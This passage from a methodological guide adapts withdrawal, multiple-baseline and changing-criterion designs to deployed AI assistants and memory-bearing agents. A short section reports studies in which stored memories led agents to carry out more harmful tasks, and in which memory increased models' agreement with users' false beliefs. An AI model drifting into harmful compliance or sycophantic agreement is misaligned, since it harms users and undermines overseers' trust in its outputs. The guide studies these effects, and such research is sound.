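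| Retraining, with a saved checkpoint (a copy of the earlier weights) | Yes, by loading the checkpoint | The serving software may have changed since she saved it |
| Retraining, without a checkpoint | No | Training the model back toward its old behavior produces a third model |
| A change in how users behave | Not reliably | Users remember what they have learned |

Retraining a model without first saving its weights rules out a withdrawal design. Kratochwill and colleagues recommend a multiple-baseline design for any intervention with permanent effects, because that design never requires a return to the earlier condition. Saving the weights before retraining keeps a withdrawal design possible and takes only some disk space.

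Even if the experimenter can undo all her own changes, she can't undo what users have learned. After two weeks of correct answers about limescale, some regular customers know that the warranty excludes it, and they will still know after the old pages are restored. They will make fewer false warranty claims, so the number of wrong answers in live conversations may stay low. This doesn't affect the engineer's 200 fixed prompts. If the error rate on those prompts returns to 30% but the number of wrong answers in live conversations stays low, the most likely reason is that customers are asking different questions.

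### The cost of taking away something that works

Restoring the old pages in the second A phase knowingly makes the assistant worse. If 150 customers a day make a false claim and the old pages raise the rate at which the assistant agrees from 18% to 29%, then over two weeks about 150 × 14 × 0.11 = 231 more customers will get a wrong answer. They will waste some time on forms, and the retailer may have to honor some promises. A company could reasonably accept this harm to find out whether its pages work.

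A retailer should not withdraw a safety measure from its assistant to test the measure's effect. For example, a line in the system prompt might make the assistant tell customers to unplug an electric heater before opening it. Deleting that line for two weeks could get someone killed, and the customers have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

The alternative is to test a separate copy of the assistant that no customer can reach. The engineer can remove the safety instruction from the copy, send it prompts about heaters and read what it advises. She can also run it alongside another copy that has the instruction, so she doesn't need phases. However, models may behave differently in a test, as Hsu and Arnesen found. She also cannot learn from such a test how many accidents the instruction prevents, because that depends on what customers ask and whether they follow the advice.

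Copying the assistant isn't always possible. The retailer's search tool, for example, holds only one set of pages. If a measure protects customers from inconvenience rather than injury, the engineer can restore the old pages only while a session runs. Six half-hour sessions would expose about 19 customers to false claims, instead of 2,100 over two weeks. However, she would miss any effect that takes longer than half an hour to appear, and frequent switching gives the search tool more chances to serve the wrong version.

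Researchers sometimes use a BAB design, in which they start with the intervention, withdraw it and then restore it. This avoids a long initial baseline when the behavior is dangerous. But it still exposes people to the danger once, and Kratochwill and colleagues consider it insufficient because it has only two phase changes. Whichever sequence the engineer chooses, she should end with the better condition in place, because this benefits the participants and repeats the comparison of most interest, as Dallery and colleagues point out.

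### Reversing a rule is a different experiment

Behavior analysts once used "withdrawal" and "reversal" for two distinct designs. In Robbie's classroom, the teacher withdrew the intervention when she stopped praising him for working. For a reversal in the narrow sense, she would have praised him whenever he was not working. Wine, Freeman and King (2015), in *Withdrawal Versus Reversal*, reviewed major journals from 2009 to 2013 and found that researchers strongly preferred the word "reversal" whether or not a study used the narrow kind.

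The difference still matters for a model that learns from rewards, such as an assistant that adjusts to customers' ratings. If the engineer stops supplying ratings, she can see what the assistant does without them. If she starts rewarding answers that customers dislike, she pushes its behavior the other way, perhaps well past its original level. This shows that rewards control the behavior but doesn't recover the baseline.

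Psychologists also use reversal-learning tasks to measure how quickly a subject adapts. The subject chooses repeatedly between two options, and the experimenter swaps which one is rewarded more. If the behavior stays the same after the swap, the researcher concludes that the subject is inflexible. In an ABAB study, behavior that stayed the same when the intervention was introduced or withdrawn would cast doubt on whether the intervention had an effect.

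Two studies from 2026 tested language models on such tasks. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play rock-paper-scissors and choose an opponent, Sam or Alex, for each round. For 40 rounds, the weaker opponent gave the model a 70% chance of winning, a 15% chance of a tie and a 15% chance of losing. For the next 40 rounds, the researchers swapped the odds, so the other opponent became the better choice. Some prompts included a hint that was true only at first, such as "Sam is not very good at this game".

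With the hint, all four models were slow to respond to the swap. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the most rigid, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted better. The effect of letting them reason at length varied by model. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt compare the models to people who keep following a rule after it has stopped working. A less psychological explanation is that developers train models to trust information in the prompt, and nothing in the prompt withdrew the hint.

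Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave no such hint and told the models that the odds might change several times. In each of 250 rounds, a model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins. Either one planet paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both paid off 50% of the time. The odds changed once the model had chosen the target planet in seven of its last ten rounds, or after 16 rounds at the latest. They followed either a fixed cycle or a random order, and each model played 200 games under each. Every prompt included the full history of choices and results.

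| | Switched planets after a loss (fixed / random) | Rounds spent on the old planet after a change (fixed / random) | Wins in 250 rounds (fixed / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% / 4% | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% / 21% | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% / 21% | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |

People in a comparison group switched after 50% of losses and stayed with the old planet for only 2.9 rounds. All three models nearly always repeated a choice that had just won, so their rigidity came mostly from not switching after losses. Choosing at random would win about 125 rounds. DeepSeek won far fewer under the fixed cycle, apparently because it was still choosing the old planet when the odds changed again.

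Wang and colleagues also conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent, even though the models won more often. Part of this may come from how the paper defines persistence. Under the random order, the odds can go from favoring one planet to 50–50 and back to favoring the same planet. A quarter of the changes that the measure covers are of this kind, and a model that keeps choosing that planet is counted as persistent even though it is right. The 400 games behind the DeepSeek figures also may not all have come from one version of the model, because the researchers used the name "deepseek-chat", which the company has repeatedly pointed to new releases.

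These results matter for an ABAB study run within a single conversation. If a user gives an instruction at the tenth message and cancels it at the twentieth, the model's earlier answers remain in its input, much like the history of choices in the planet game. GPT-5.2 took between 7 and 11 rounds to leave the old planet, so a phase of six messages could end before the behavior changes. The engineer avoids this problem by starting a new conversation for every prompt.

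## Staggering a change that cannot be undone

The engineer could withdraw the new help pages because she had saved copies of the old ones, but some changes cannot be undone. Suppose the retailer runs four online shops, which sell kitchenware, garden equipment, toys and furniture. Each has its own assistant, and all four run on the same rented model. The retailer is replacing the assistants' search tool, and the old supplier closes a shop's account on the day that shop moves to the new tool.

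The engineer can still choose when each shop moves, which is enough for a multiple-baseline design. She records a baseline in all four shops, moves one, and keeps measuring the other three while they stay on the old tool. Later she moves the others, one at a time. If each assistant agrees with fewer false claims soon after its own shop's move, and not before, any rival explanation would require a separate coincidence for every shop.

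Each shop is a tier. Slocum and colleagues define the design as one whose tiers differ in the calendar date of the change, the number of days in the baseline and the number of sessions in the baseline. Different dates guard against history effects, different numbers of days against maturation, and different numbers of sessions against testing effects. Only history threatens an assistant without a memory, so the dates matter most. In *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*, Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) call a study a "quasi-multiple baseline" if only the dates differ. They accept such a study if the researcher can explain why the other threats are implausible.

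In one review that Slocum and colleagues cite, multiple-baseline designs made up 79% of the single-case literature, including 25% that mixed or combined designs. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes one such combination, in which eight adults with severe disabilities went through the same sequence of treatments and withdrawals with phases of different lengths.

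### Choosing the tiers

Psychologists usually stagger an intervention across people, behaviors or settings. A deployed model offers more choices:

| Tiers | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors of one model | Promising refunds, agreeing with false claims, inventing delivery dates | Training against one may change the others |
| Deployments | Four shops' assistants on one base model | A provider's update reaches all of them |
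| User groups | Customers in different regions | Customers may tell each other what they have learned |
| Languages | The same assistant in English, German and Polish | The change may spread between languages, or work in only some of them |
| Separate models | Assistants from three providers | Each is a different case, and each has its own updates |

Languages are convenient tiers because the engineer can translate one probe set, but the same instruction may have opposite effects in different languages. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which covers 16 languages, reports that the effect of safety interventions on groups of AI agents could reverse in this way. If an instruction helps in English and does harm in Polish, a study with languages as tiers will give inconsistent results, even though the instruction has a real effect in both.

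### Behaviors that share weights

Using several behaviors of one model as tiers is even riskier if the intervention is training. Suppose the engineer runs her own copy of an open model and wants to train three faults out of it. In week 3 she trains it to stop promising refunds, and in the same week its agreement with false claims falls from 30% to 20%. When she trains it to stop agreeing with false claims in week 5, agreement falls only to 18%.

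The training may have worked better than she planned and made the model more careful in general. But a change in an untreated tier is also the usual sign of an outside event, and she can't tell from her data which explanation is right. The untreated behavior no longer shows what would have happened without training. Slocum and colleagues trace this problem to a 1975 paper by Kazdin and Kopel, who noticed that the design relies on two assumptions that are in tension. The intervention must affect only one tier, but any outside event must also affect the others, or nobody will notice it.

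Shared weights make the first assumption doubtful, because training a model for one purpose can change its other behavior, as Gao and colleagues found. It is hard to predict which behaviors will change together, but the engineer, unlike a psychologist, can find out in advance. She trains a spare copy of the model against refund promises alone and checks whether the other two faults change. If they do, she needs different tiers.

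Separate deployments avoid the problem if each has its own prompt or adapter. An instruction in the kitchen shop's system prompt affects only that shop's conversations. A detachable adapter confines the effects of training to one shop if the serving software applies it only to that shop's requests. The engineer also has to check that the shops don't share anything else that could carry the effect from one to another, such as a memory store or a search index.

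This arrangement comes close to satisfying both of Kazdin and Kopel's assumptions, which is rarely possible in research with people. Each change the engineer makes affects only one shop, while a change to the base model affects all four.

### Four shops and one silent update

The shops move to the new search tool at the start of weeks 3, 5, 7 and 9. The engineer could have drawn the dates at random, as researchers did in three reading and writing studies that *Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments* (2026) reanalyzes. Every morning she sends each assistant 200 false claims about its shop's products. On the Monday of week 6, the provider installs an unannounced update, and the assistants' agreement with the false claims falls by about 6 points in every shop.

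These are the weekly averages, in percent, with the new tool in bold:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 31 | 29 | **20** | **19** | **21** | **15** | **13** | **14** | **15** | **13** |
| Garden | 25 | 27 | 26 | 26 | **16** | **10** | **11** | **9** | **10** | **10** |
| Toys | 34 | 35 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 28 | **18** | **17** | **19** | **18** |
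| Furniture | 28 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 22 | 21 | 23 | **12** | **12** |

The garden shop's agreement rate fell from 26% to 16% in the week of the move and to 10% the week after, but the new tool probably didn't cause the second drop. The toy and furniture shops still had the old tool in that second week, week 6, and their rates fell by 5 and 6 points, which the new tool can't have caused. Without those two shops for comparison, the garden shop's results would look like a 16-point effect that took two weeks to develop.

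To estimate the tool's effect, the engineer compares only weeks on the same side of the update. Before the update, the kitchen shop falls from 30% to 20% and the garden shop from 26% to 16%. After it, the toy shop falls from 28% to 18% and the furniture shop from 22% to 12%. The effect is 10 percentage points in every shop, though real data would vary more.

If she had compared whole phases instead, she would have found reductions of 13.75 to 15 points. The extra 4 or 5 points come from the update, which lowered the figures for most of the weeks with the new tool but few of the weeks with the old one. Even if the tool had done nothing, this comparison would have shown an improvement in all four shops. Staggering the dates does not prevent this mistake. The engineer has to look for a change at each move, not just a difference between the phase averages.

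Her conclusion depends on what the provider changed. If it changed a filter or the serving software, she has four demonstrations on the same model. If it changed the weights, she has two on the old model and two on the new one, so neither model reaches the usual three. The agreement between them is encouraging, but she shouldn't report it as four demonstrations on one model. A fifth shop would have solved this problem, because a single update would leave at least three of the five moves on the same side. If the update might coincide with a move and spoil that demonstration, she needs six shops.

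Suppose the update had arrived in week 7, on the day the toy shop moved. Agreement there would have fallen from 34% to 18%, but agreement at the furniture shop, which had not yet moved, would also have fallen that week, from 28% to 22%. Without that comparison, the engineer might have concluded that the tool worked unusually well for toys. If the update affected both shops equally, it accounts for 6 of the 16 points and the tool for 10. Because the equal effect is an assumption, it is safer not to count that move as a demonstration. The other three moves are unaffected.

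If the update had coincided with the last move, in week 9, no shop would have been still waiting to move. But the update's effect would have been visible in the three shops that had already moved, as long as their rates were still high enough to fall, because the rates would have dropped in a week when nothing else changed for those shops.

### The dispute over running tiers at the same time

So far the engineer has measured all four shops on the same days, which makes the design concurrent. In a nonconcurrent design, the tiers may run in different months. Hayes and, in a separate article, Watson and Workman proposed this in 1981 because clients with the same problem rarely come to a clinic at the same time.

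Most textbooks describe nonconcurrent designs as weaker. In a concurrent design, an outside event that changes the treated tier should also change the tiers still waiting for the intervention. If those tiers stay level, the researcher takes this as evidence that no such event occurred. A nonconcurrent design has no data from other tiers on the day the treated tier changes. Cooper and colleagues' textbook adds that nonconcurrent designs lack the verification step, since nothing confirms that the behavior would have stayed the same without the intervention.

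Slocum and colleagues disagree. They argue that it is enough to compare each tier before and after its own change, without the comparison across tiers that the textbooks emphasize, as long as the change in behavior repeats in several tiers. If behavior changes soon after the intervention in three tiers, on three well-separated dates, a skeptic has to suppose three separate coincidences, whether or not the tiers overlapped in time.

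They also think a level baseline in an untreated tier is weak evidence. An event, such as one participant's illness, may reach only one tier. Another may reach every tier but change behavior in only one. In their example, everyone in a group home gets peanut butter sandwiches for lunch, and only the residents with a mild allergy behave differently afterward.

The journal published five commentaries. Horner and Machalicek (*Honoring Uncontrolled Events*, 2022) agreed that nonconcurrent designs deserve a higher status but thought that concurrent designs control threats better and should still be preferred. Kratochwill, Levin and colleagues (*Examining and Enhancing the Methodological Quality of Nonconcurrent Multiple-Baseline Designs*, 2022) largely agreed, and suggested strengthening nonconcurrent designs with randomization and replication. Two more commentaries treated neither design as better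 in general. Only Kennedy rejected the argument outright, holding that a nonconcurrent design does not control for history.

In their reply, Slocum and colleagues object that Kennedy offers no reasoning for this. They also argue that the comparison across tiers can make researchers overconfident, and that it often leads to short gaps between the changes, because nobody wants to keep a participant waiting for months. The comparison works best when the tiers are exposed to the same events, which is also when a single event can distort the results most. The gap between the changes then has to be long enough to tell the event's effect from the intervention's, and they say that with such a gap, the comparison within tiers is already enough.

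The reply also discusses an example by Horner and Machalicek in which three teachers share one copy of an enjoyable social studies program. Each teacher happens to start using it on the day the researchers introduce their own intervention in that classroom. All three classes improve because of the program, but the researchers credit their intervention. Slocum and colleagues answer that no three-tier design can guard against three perfectly timed coincidences, and that a concurrent design with the same dates would fail too.

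When the alternative explanation is a provider's update, Slocum and colleagues are right about whether the intervention had an effect. A single update on one date can't produce sudden drops in four shops at two-week intervals. The engineer could have measured each shop in a different season and still had good evidence that the tool had an effect.

But the objections to comparing across tiers are much weaker here. An update to a shared endpoint normally reaches every shop, whereas an illness reaches one pupil, so untreated shops are much better than untreated pupils for detecting outside events. Measuring the shops together adds no risk, because they are exposed to the same updates either way. Waiting doesn't distress an assistant either, though it leaves the shop's customers with the old tool for longer.

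Concurrent designs are also hard to run with people. Slocum and colleagues point out that every tier must complete each session before any tier begins the next, which is difficult when participants fall ill. *The Effects of Video Visual Scene Displays on the Symbolic Communication*, a study of preschool children, used a nonconcurrent design partly because of absences and therapy appointments, though it notes that this design may control some confounding variables less well. A program that sends four sets of messages every morning avoids these scheduling problems.

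A nonconcurrent design has another disadvantage for a rented model. If the kitchen shop's phases run in January and the furniture shop's in June, the provider may have replaced the model in between, and the results would then come from different cases. They could help show whether the tool works on several versions, but they wouldn't be three demonstrations on the same one. The engineer should therefore run her tiers concurrently when they share an endpoint, and use the nonconcurrent design to repeat the study on later models. If she has to run tiers separately, log probabilities from the monitoring prompts can partly replace the missing comparison.

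Both designs have trouble with a gradual rollout. The untreated shops are poor at revealing an update that reaches one account at a time, since it may reach the toy shop's account weeks before the furniture shop's. This is the shared textbook problem again, with the provider spreading the update from shop to shop. To be mistaken for the engineer's change, the update would still have to reach the shops on the same dates. She can make that less likely by sending all four shops' requests through one account and by choosing dates that don't follow the provider's announced release schedule.

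An update that reaches all four shops at once may still change only one of them. A stricter filter for questions about child safety, for example, would mostly affect the toy shop. If it arrived on the day of the toy shop's move, the other shops' data would stay level and falsely reassure the engineer, as Slocum and colleagues describe. She would have to rely on the other shops' moves.

### How many tiers

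Slocum and colleagues consider three tiers enough under ideal conditions, with long gaps, clear results and no particular reason to expect trouble. Lanovaz and Turgeon (2020), in *How Many Tiers Do We Need?*, tested the effect of requiring every tier to show a clear change.

They simulated 10,000 studies, each with five tiers of 20 data points. The intervention had no effect in half of the studies and raised the behavior by 3 standard deviations on average in the other half, which is close to the engineer's 10 points with a standard deviation of 3.2. They judged each tier by the dual-criteria method, which extends the baseline's average and trend line into the next phase. A tier shows a clear change if enough points in that phase fall beyond both lines.

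| Tiers in the study | Tiers that must show a clear change | False positives | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.7% | 80.4% |
| 3 | At least 2 | 1.7% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 54.2% |
| 4 | At least 3 | 0.2% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 4 | Under 0.1% | 44.8% |
| 5 | At least 3 | 0.5% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 5 | Under 0.1% | 37.0% |

Requiring all three tiers to change would miss almost half of real effects if each tier independently has an 80% chance of showing the effect. The chance that all three show it is 0.8³, or 51%. Adding tiers lowers the chance of detecting an effect if every tier must show it, but raises that chance if three are enough.

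Many researchers judge graphs by eye, so Lanovaz and Turgeon also had two professors of behavior analysis inspect 300 new three-tier studies, one tier at a time. The professors agreed on 87% of the tiers. But small differences in strictness on single tiers become large when all three tiers have to show a change. Under that requirement, one professor detected 79% of the real effects and the other only 40%.

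These results seem to support a rule of two tiers out of three, but Lanovaz and Turgeon advise against adopting one until an independent team has replicated their work. A deployed model calls for further caution because the simulated tiers had independent noise, while a change by the provider can affect every tier on the same endpoint. Suppose the intervention does nothing and an update makes one tier show a clear change. A false positive in either of the other two tiers would then satisfy the rule, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.923², or about 15%, instead of the 1.7% in the table. The actual chance would be higher, because the update would also disturb the other tiers' phase averages.

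The engineer would do better to recruit five or six tiers and require at least three clear changes on one version of the model. She also has 70 sessions per shop, compared with 20 data points in the simulation, so she should miss fewer real effects than the table suggests.

### Raising a setting step by step

A changing-criterion design can test a change that comes in degrees by making it one step at a time in a single series. *The Changing Criterion Design* (Hartmann and Hall, 1976) describes a boy in a class for children with behavior disorders who solved fewer and fewer division problems until he solved none. His teacher then let him go to recess and play basketball once he had solved two. After three days of success, she raised the requirement to three, then to four, and so on. He solved exactly the required number on every day but one.

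Each phase serves as the baseline for the next, so the design doesn't require a return to the original behavior. Hartmann and Hall also reanalyzed a program in which a smoker's daily limit fell in small steps from 46 cigarettes, with fines for exceeding it. For four of the limits, they calculated how often the smoker met each one. The smoker met a limit on no more than 29% of the days in any week before it came into force, and on every day afterward. Plotted this way, the limits look like the tiers of a four-tier multiple-baseline study.

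A model's reasoning effort could take the place of the teacher's requirement. A side-by-side comparison would be easier for fresh conversations, but the stepwise design is more useful for an agent working in a live environment, such as one that checks the retailer's invoices and emails suppliers about mistakes. Suppose the agent runs for two weeks at low effort, then two at medium and two at high, while an accountant reviews a sample of its work each day. The accountant finds that it misses 24% of the mistakes at low effort, 18% at medium and 12% at high.

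A steady improvement unrelated to the setting could produce the same averages. If the share of missed mistakes fell by 3 percentage points every week, the weekly results would be 25.5, 22.5, 19.5, 16.5, 13.5 and 10.5%, and the two-week averages would again be 24, 18 and 12%. The engineer therefore has to check the weekly results within each phase. If the setting is causing the improvement, the share should drop soon after each change and then level off. Hartmann and Hall consider this stability between steps crucial.

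They recommend phases of different lengths, so that a natural cycle in the behavior can't match the steps, and steps large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. The baseline should be level or getting worse, though they admit that the smoker's was neither. When the behavior doesn't follow the steps closely, they suggest returning briefly to an earlier step. The boy's teacher once lowered the requirement by one problem, and the boy solved one fewer.

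For the invoice agent, returning from high to medium effort would be the most informative step. If the share of missed mistakes goes back up to 18%, neither a steady improvement nor a single update would explain it well. The engineer can do this without going back to low effort, where the agent made the most mistakes. *Type I error rates and power of two randomization test procedures* (Manolov and Tanious, 2023) also found such returns beneficial in simulations. About 28 to 30 measurements could be enough to detect an effect if successive results were independent, but more were needed if each result resembled the one before.

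A graded setting still gives weaker evidence than the boy's arithmetic did. His teacher set an exact number each day and he matched it, a pattern few outside events could produce. "Medium effort" doesn't specify an error rate, so the engineer can predict only the direction of each change. A limit on answer length is an exact number, but if the serving software cuts off the text at 200 words, a perfect match shows only that the software works. She should also expect extra effort to stop helping at some point. If the agent does no better at maximum effort than at high, the earlier steps still count as evidence, provided she predicted the plateau before she began.

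## Studying an agent whose memory changes as it works

The retailer's invoice agent keeps notes on its suppliers. Its weights stay fixed, but by the third phase of a study it has notes it lacked in the first. In this respect it is more like Robbie, the pupil in the 1968 study, than an assistant that starts each conversation afresh. Nobody could erase Robbie's memory of being praised, but the engineer can do something similar with the agent, though only if she prepares for it.

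### From one invoice to the next decision

Suppose a packaging supplier called Harlow charges $4.40 for a box that its contract prices at $4.00. The agent emails Harlow, which replies that the retailer agreed to the increase in March. The agent approves the invoice and saves the note "Harlow charges 10% above contract, as agreed." On Friday it condenses the week's notes into a summary that includes the line "Price differences at packaging suppliers are usually agreed."

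A month later, a different packaging supplier overcharges by 10%. The agent searches its memory for similar cases, and the software adds the line from the summary to the model's input. The agent approves the invoice without asking anyone.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes this cycle as reading from memory, acting and writing back. The model stays the same, but it chooses different actions because its memory has changed. The model also writes most of that memory itself. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. When the model writes a new memory, the software shows it earlier ones, so a mistake in one note can spread to later ones, as it did in the Friday summary.

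### Maturation with fixed weights

Maturation can improve an agent's performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights saved feedback on its work in memory. With Mistral Large as the model, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only search a fixed set of documents.

Accumulated memory can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks without the memories and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so the longer input did not cause the increase. In a simulated household, the rate of harmful actions rose early for all seven models and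 did not return to its starting level for any of them. The memories mostly recorded how to complete tasks, not when to refuse them.

Memory may affect agreement with false claims too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with a memory system deferred to users' mistaken beliefs more than models that read the earlier conversations. Extracting memories from conversations substantially increased this deference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) associated stored user profiles with 16% to 45% more such agreement in three models, but found no significant change in GPT 5.1. If the retailer gives its support assistant a memory of each customer, the engineer can't assume that a 30% baseline will stay level.

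An agent matures as it works, so a week without work changes little unless the software reorganizes the memory on a schedule. The engineer should therefore log how many notes the agent has written by each session, as well as the date. She can also speed up this process in a copy of the agent by giving it a month of old invoices in an afternoon.

### What AgingBench measured

The most detailed measurements of decline come from AgingBench, a benchmark that Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a later revision covers ten memory systems, six models and more than 400 runs. It distinguishes four kinds of decline, which correspond roughly to maturation and history:

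| Kind of decline | What happens | Threat in a single-case study |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The agent drops or blurs a detail when it writes or rewrites its memory | Maturation |
| Interference | The memory still holds the detail, but similar entries crowd it out | Maturation |
| Revision | A fact changes, and the agent keeps using the old value | Mostly history, because the change comes from outside; it gets worse as old values pile up |
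| Maintenance | Someone replaces the model or reorganizes the memory, and the agent loses knowledge it had | History |

The researchers generated long series of conversations between a user and an assistant. In the main experiments, each series had 50 sessions, and the user stated the key facts in the first eight. For example, he might mention his library membership number, and later sessions would mention other people's numbers. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers froze the assistant's memory, asked about the facts and scored the answers against an answer key.

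To measure maintenance, they replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 and compared the result with a paired run that had no replacement. The model that read the memory and answered the questions stayed the same.

These are the losses for four of the memory systems, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-4o mini and the second for the much newer GPT-6 Luna. In the last column, the named model built the memory and the other took over:

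| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an outdated value | Extra facts lost after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the raw conversation and searches it | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 | −21 / 18 |
| One summary, rewritten after every session | 88 / 56 | 15 / 21 | 56 / 13 | −3 / 24 |
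| Mem0, which extracts separate facts | 10 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 87 / 35 | −1 / 1 |

The system that stores the raw conversation kept all of it, yet its accuracy fell by 37 points with either model. With GPT-4o mini, it rarely responded "I don't know" and increasingly gave a number that belonged to someone else. Using a newer model helped the notebook system much more, and in that system the model also decided what to write down.

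But a newer model is not always a safer replacement. Another system keeps the latest session word for word and combines older ones into a summary. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over such a memory from Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than in the run without a replacement.

The effect of a replacement varied a lot between series. For notebooks that GPT-6 Luna built, the extra loss averaged 18 points, with a standard deviation of 25. With 18 series, the standard error is about 6 points, so the extra loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

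Maturation and history are easy to confuse here from a graph alone. Replacing the model on a single date can cause a slow decline, because the new model gradually rewrites the memory. Maturation can also be abrupt. In one run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes in a single update after session 24 and kept five, though nobody outside the agent had done anything. The engineer can tell these cases apart if she has both a log of changes to the memory and the results of monitoring prompts that bypass it. The usual two weeks of data collection after a version update may also be too short, because the new model may still be rewriting the old notes.

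She can't use AgingBench to predict how fast her agent will decline, because its conversations are synthetic and its main experiments pack 200 sessions' worth of competing material into 50. Most of its questions ask for a name or a number, so it shows that agents lose track of facts, but not that they become more likely to promise refunds.

### Notes that outlast the instruction

Suppose the invoice agent misses 24% of mistakes, and the engineer adds an instruction to compare every price with the contract. The miss rate falls to 12%. After two weeks she deletes the instruction, but the rate rises only to 17%, because the agent still reads notes it wrote, such as "Harlow: check prices against the contract". This carryover prevents a full return to baseline.

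The closest experiment is in Tallam (2026), *Layered Mutability*. Tallam changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive and let it store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0 with the new description and the memories, then fell to 5.4 with the original description restored. By that measure, 68% of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0)).

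The result is consistent with carryover but doesn't establish it. Tallam used only five test tasks, and the users' preferences for speed could have made the agent more decisive even under the original description, a combination Tallam did not test.

A follow-up with two other models used 50 unrelated questions and answers as the memory. The models' answers again stayed far from the originals after the description was restored. But as Tallam acknowledges, no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. The study also set the distance for the original condition to zero by comparing each answer with itself, although two ordinary answers to the same prompt usually differ.

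Even a numerical setting can have lasting effects if it controls the size of the memory. In *CrystalMem*, Wu and Huang (2026) cut agents' storage in steps to a quarter of its original size, then restored it in full. With four existing memory-management methods, performance recovered to only 71–89% of its earlier level, because the deleted entries did not return with the space. Wu and Huang's own method, which keeps enough of each entry to rebuild it, reached 98%. In an ABAB study that tests a smaller memory, the second baseline will therefore probably be worse than the first.

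### Why waiting does not clear a memory

In drug trials, researchers often leave a washout period between treatments so that the body can clear the first drug. If a drug's half-life is one day, less than 1% remains after a week. An agent's notes, however, stay in memory unless the software deletes them.

Suppose the invoice agent writes ten notes a week and its search is equally likely to return any of them. After two weeks of baseline and two weeks with the instruction, half of its 40 notes come from the instruction phase. After w more weeks, the share is

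20 / (40 + 10w).

Two weeks into the second baseline, a third of the notes the agent retrieves still come from the instruction phase. The share doesn't fall to 10% until week 16. The share of notes affected by that phase would be higher, because the agent bases some new notes on old ones.

It is easy to miss copies when deleting an agent's notes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in users' conversations, had the software summarize the conversations, and then tried several ways of deleting the codes. When they deleted a code only from the original record, they could still recover it from the summaries in about 20% of cases, about the same rate as when they deleted nothing. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned record, removing the affected summaries, and blacking out the code each reduced the rate to zero.

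That test covered only 50 conversations and looked for exact copies of a code. An instruction's influence is harder to find because the agent can paraphrase the instruction. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied facts that one message states and that a reader can also infer from several others. After they deleted the message stating the fact, a model that received all the remaining evidence could still work out 85–99% of the facts. After they deleted ten more messages that the model itself had selected, it could still work out 39–76%.

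What the agent finds through its own search matters more for a washout. That figure fell further, but in the simplest system it was still 57–60%, down from 91–95% before the deletion. The invoice agent might similarly have noted "Harlow overcharged us three times in May". The note doesn't mention the instruction, but the agent found those overcharges because of it, and the note will keep the agent suspicious of Harlow.

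*Forget the Lineage* found that one version of Mem0 copies the text of each deleted memory into a history table. These copies matter for privacy, but they affect an experiment only if the agent can read them. The engineer needs to clear everything the agent can retrieve, and the only dependable way is to restore a copy of the memory saved before the agent received the instruction.

### Restoring, forking, freezing or accepting the change

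The engineer has four main options, and they differ in how closely the study resembles the agent's normal work:

| Option | Steps | What it controls | Effect on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved memory | Save the memory after the first baseline; reload it before each later phase | Carryover, and differences in maturation between the later phases | The agent forgets real events that still matter |
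| Fork the agent | Copy the agent and its memory; run one branch with the instruction and one without, on the same work | Carryover, maturation and history | Only one branch can act on the outside world |
| Freeze memory during measurement | At each session, run the probe set on a copy of the memory and then discard the copy | Testing effects only | Little, because the working agent continues as usual |
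| Accept the change as lasting | Give the instruction to several agents on different dates and leave it in place | History and maturation, if the dates are far enough apart | Closest to normal use |

A saved copy of the agent's memory has to include everything the agent reads, such as its notes, summaries, search index, stored answers and working files. After the copy is restored, suppliers still remember events that the agent has forgotten. If a supplier, Harlow, refunded an overcharge during the instruction phase, the restored agent won't remember the refund and may demand it again. Restoration therefore works best when a separate database records payments and open disputes, and the agent checks it before acting.

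Forking gives the cleanest comparison, and the paired runs in AgingBench work on this principle. But the branch that can't send emails has to use recorded replies, which may not fit the questions it asks. Identical branches also diverge by chance, as Gonuguntla found with software agents, and one odd note in the first week can influence everything that follows. If the scores of identical branches have a standard deviation of 4 points after two weeks, the difference between one pair has a standard error of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points. Averaging eight pairs would reduce it to 2 points.

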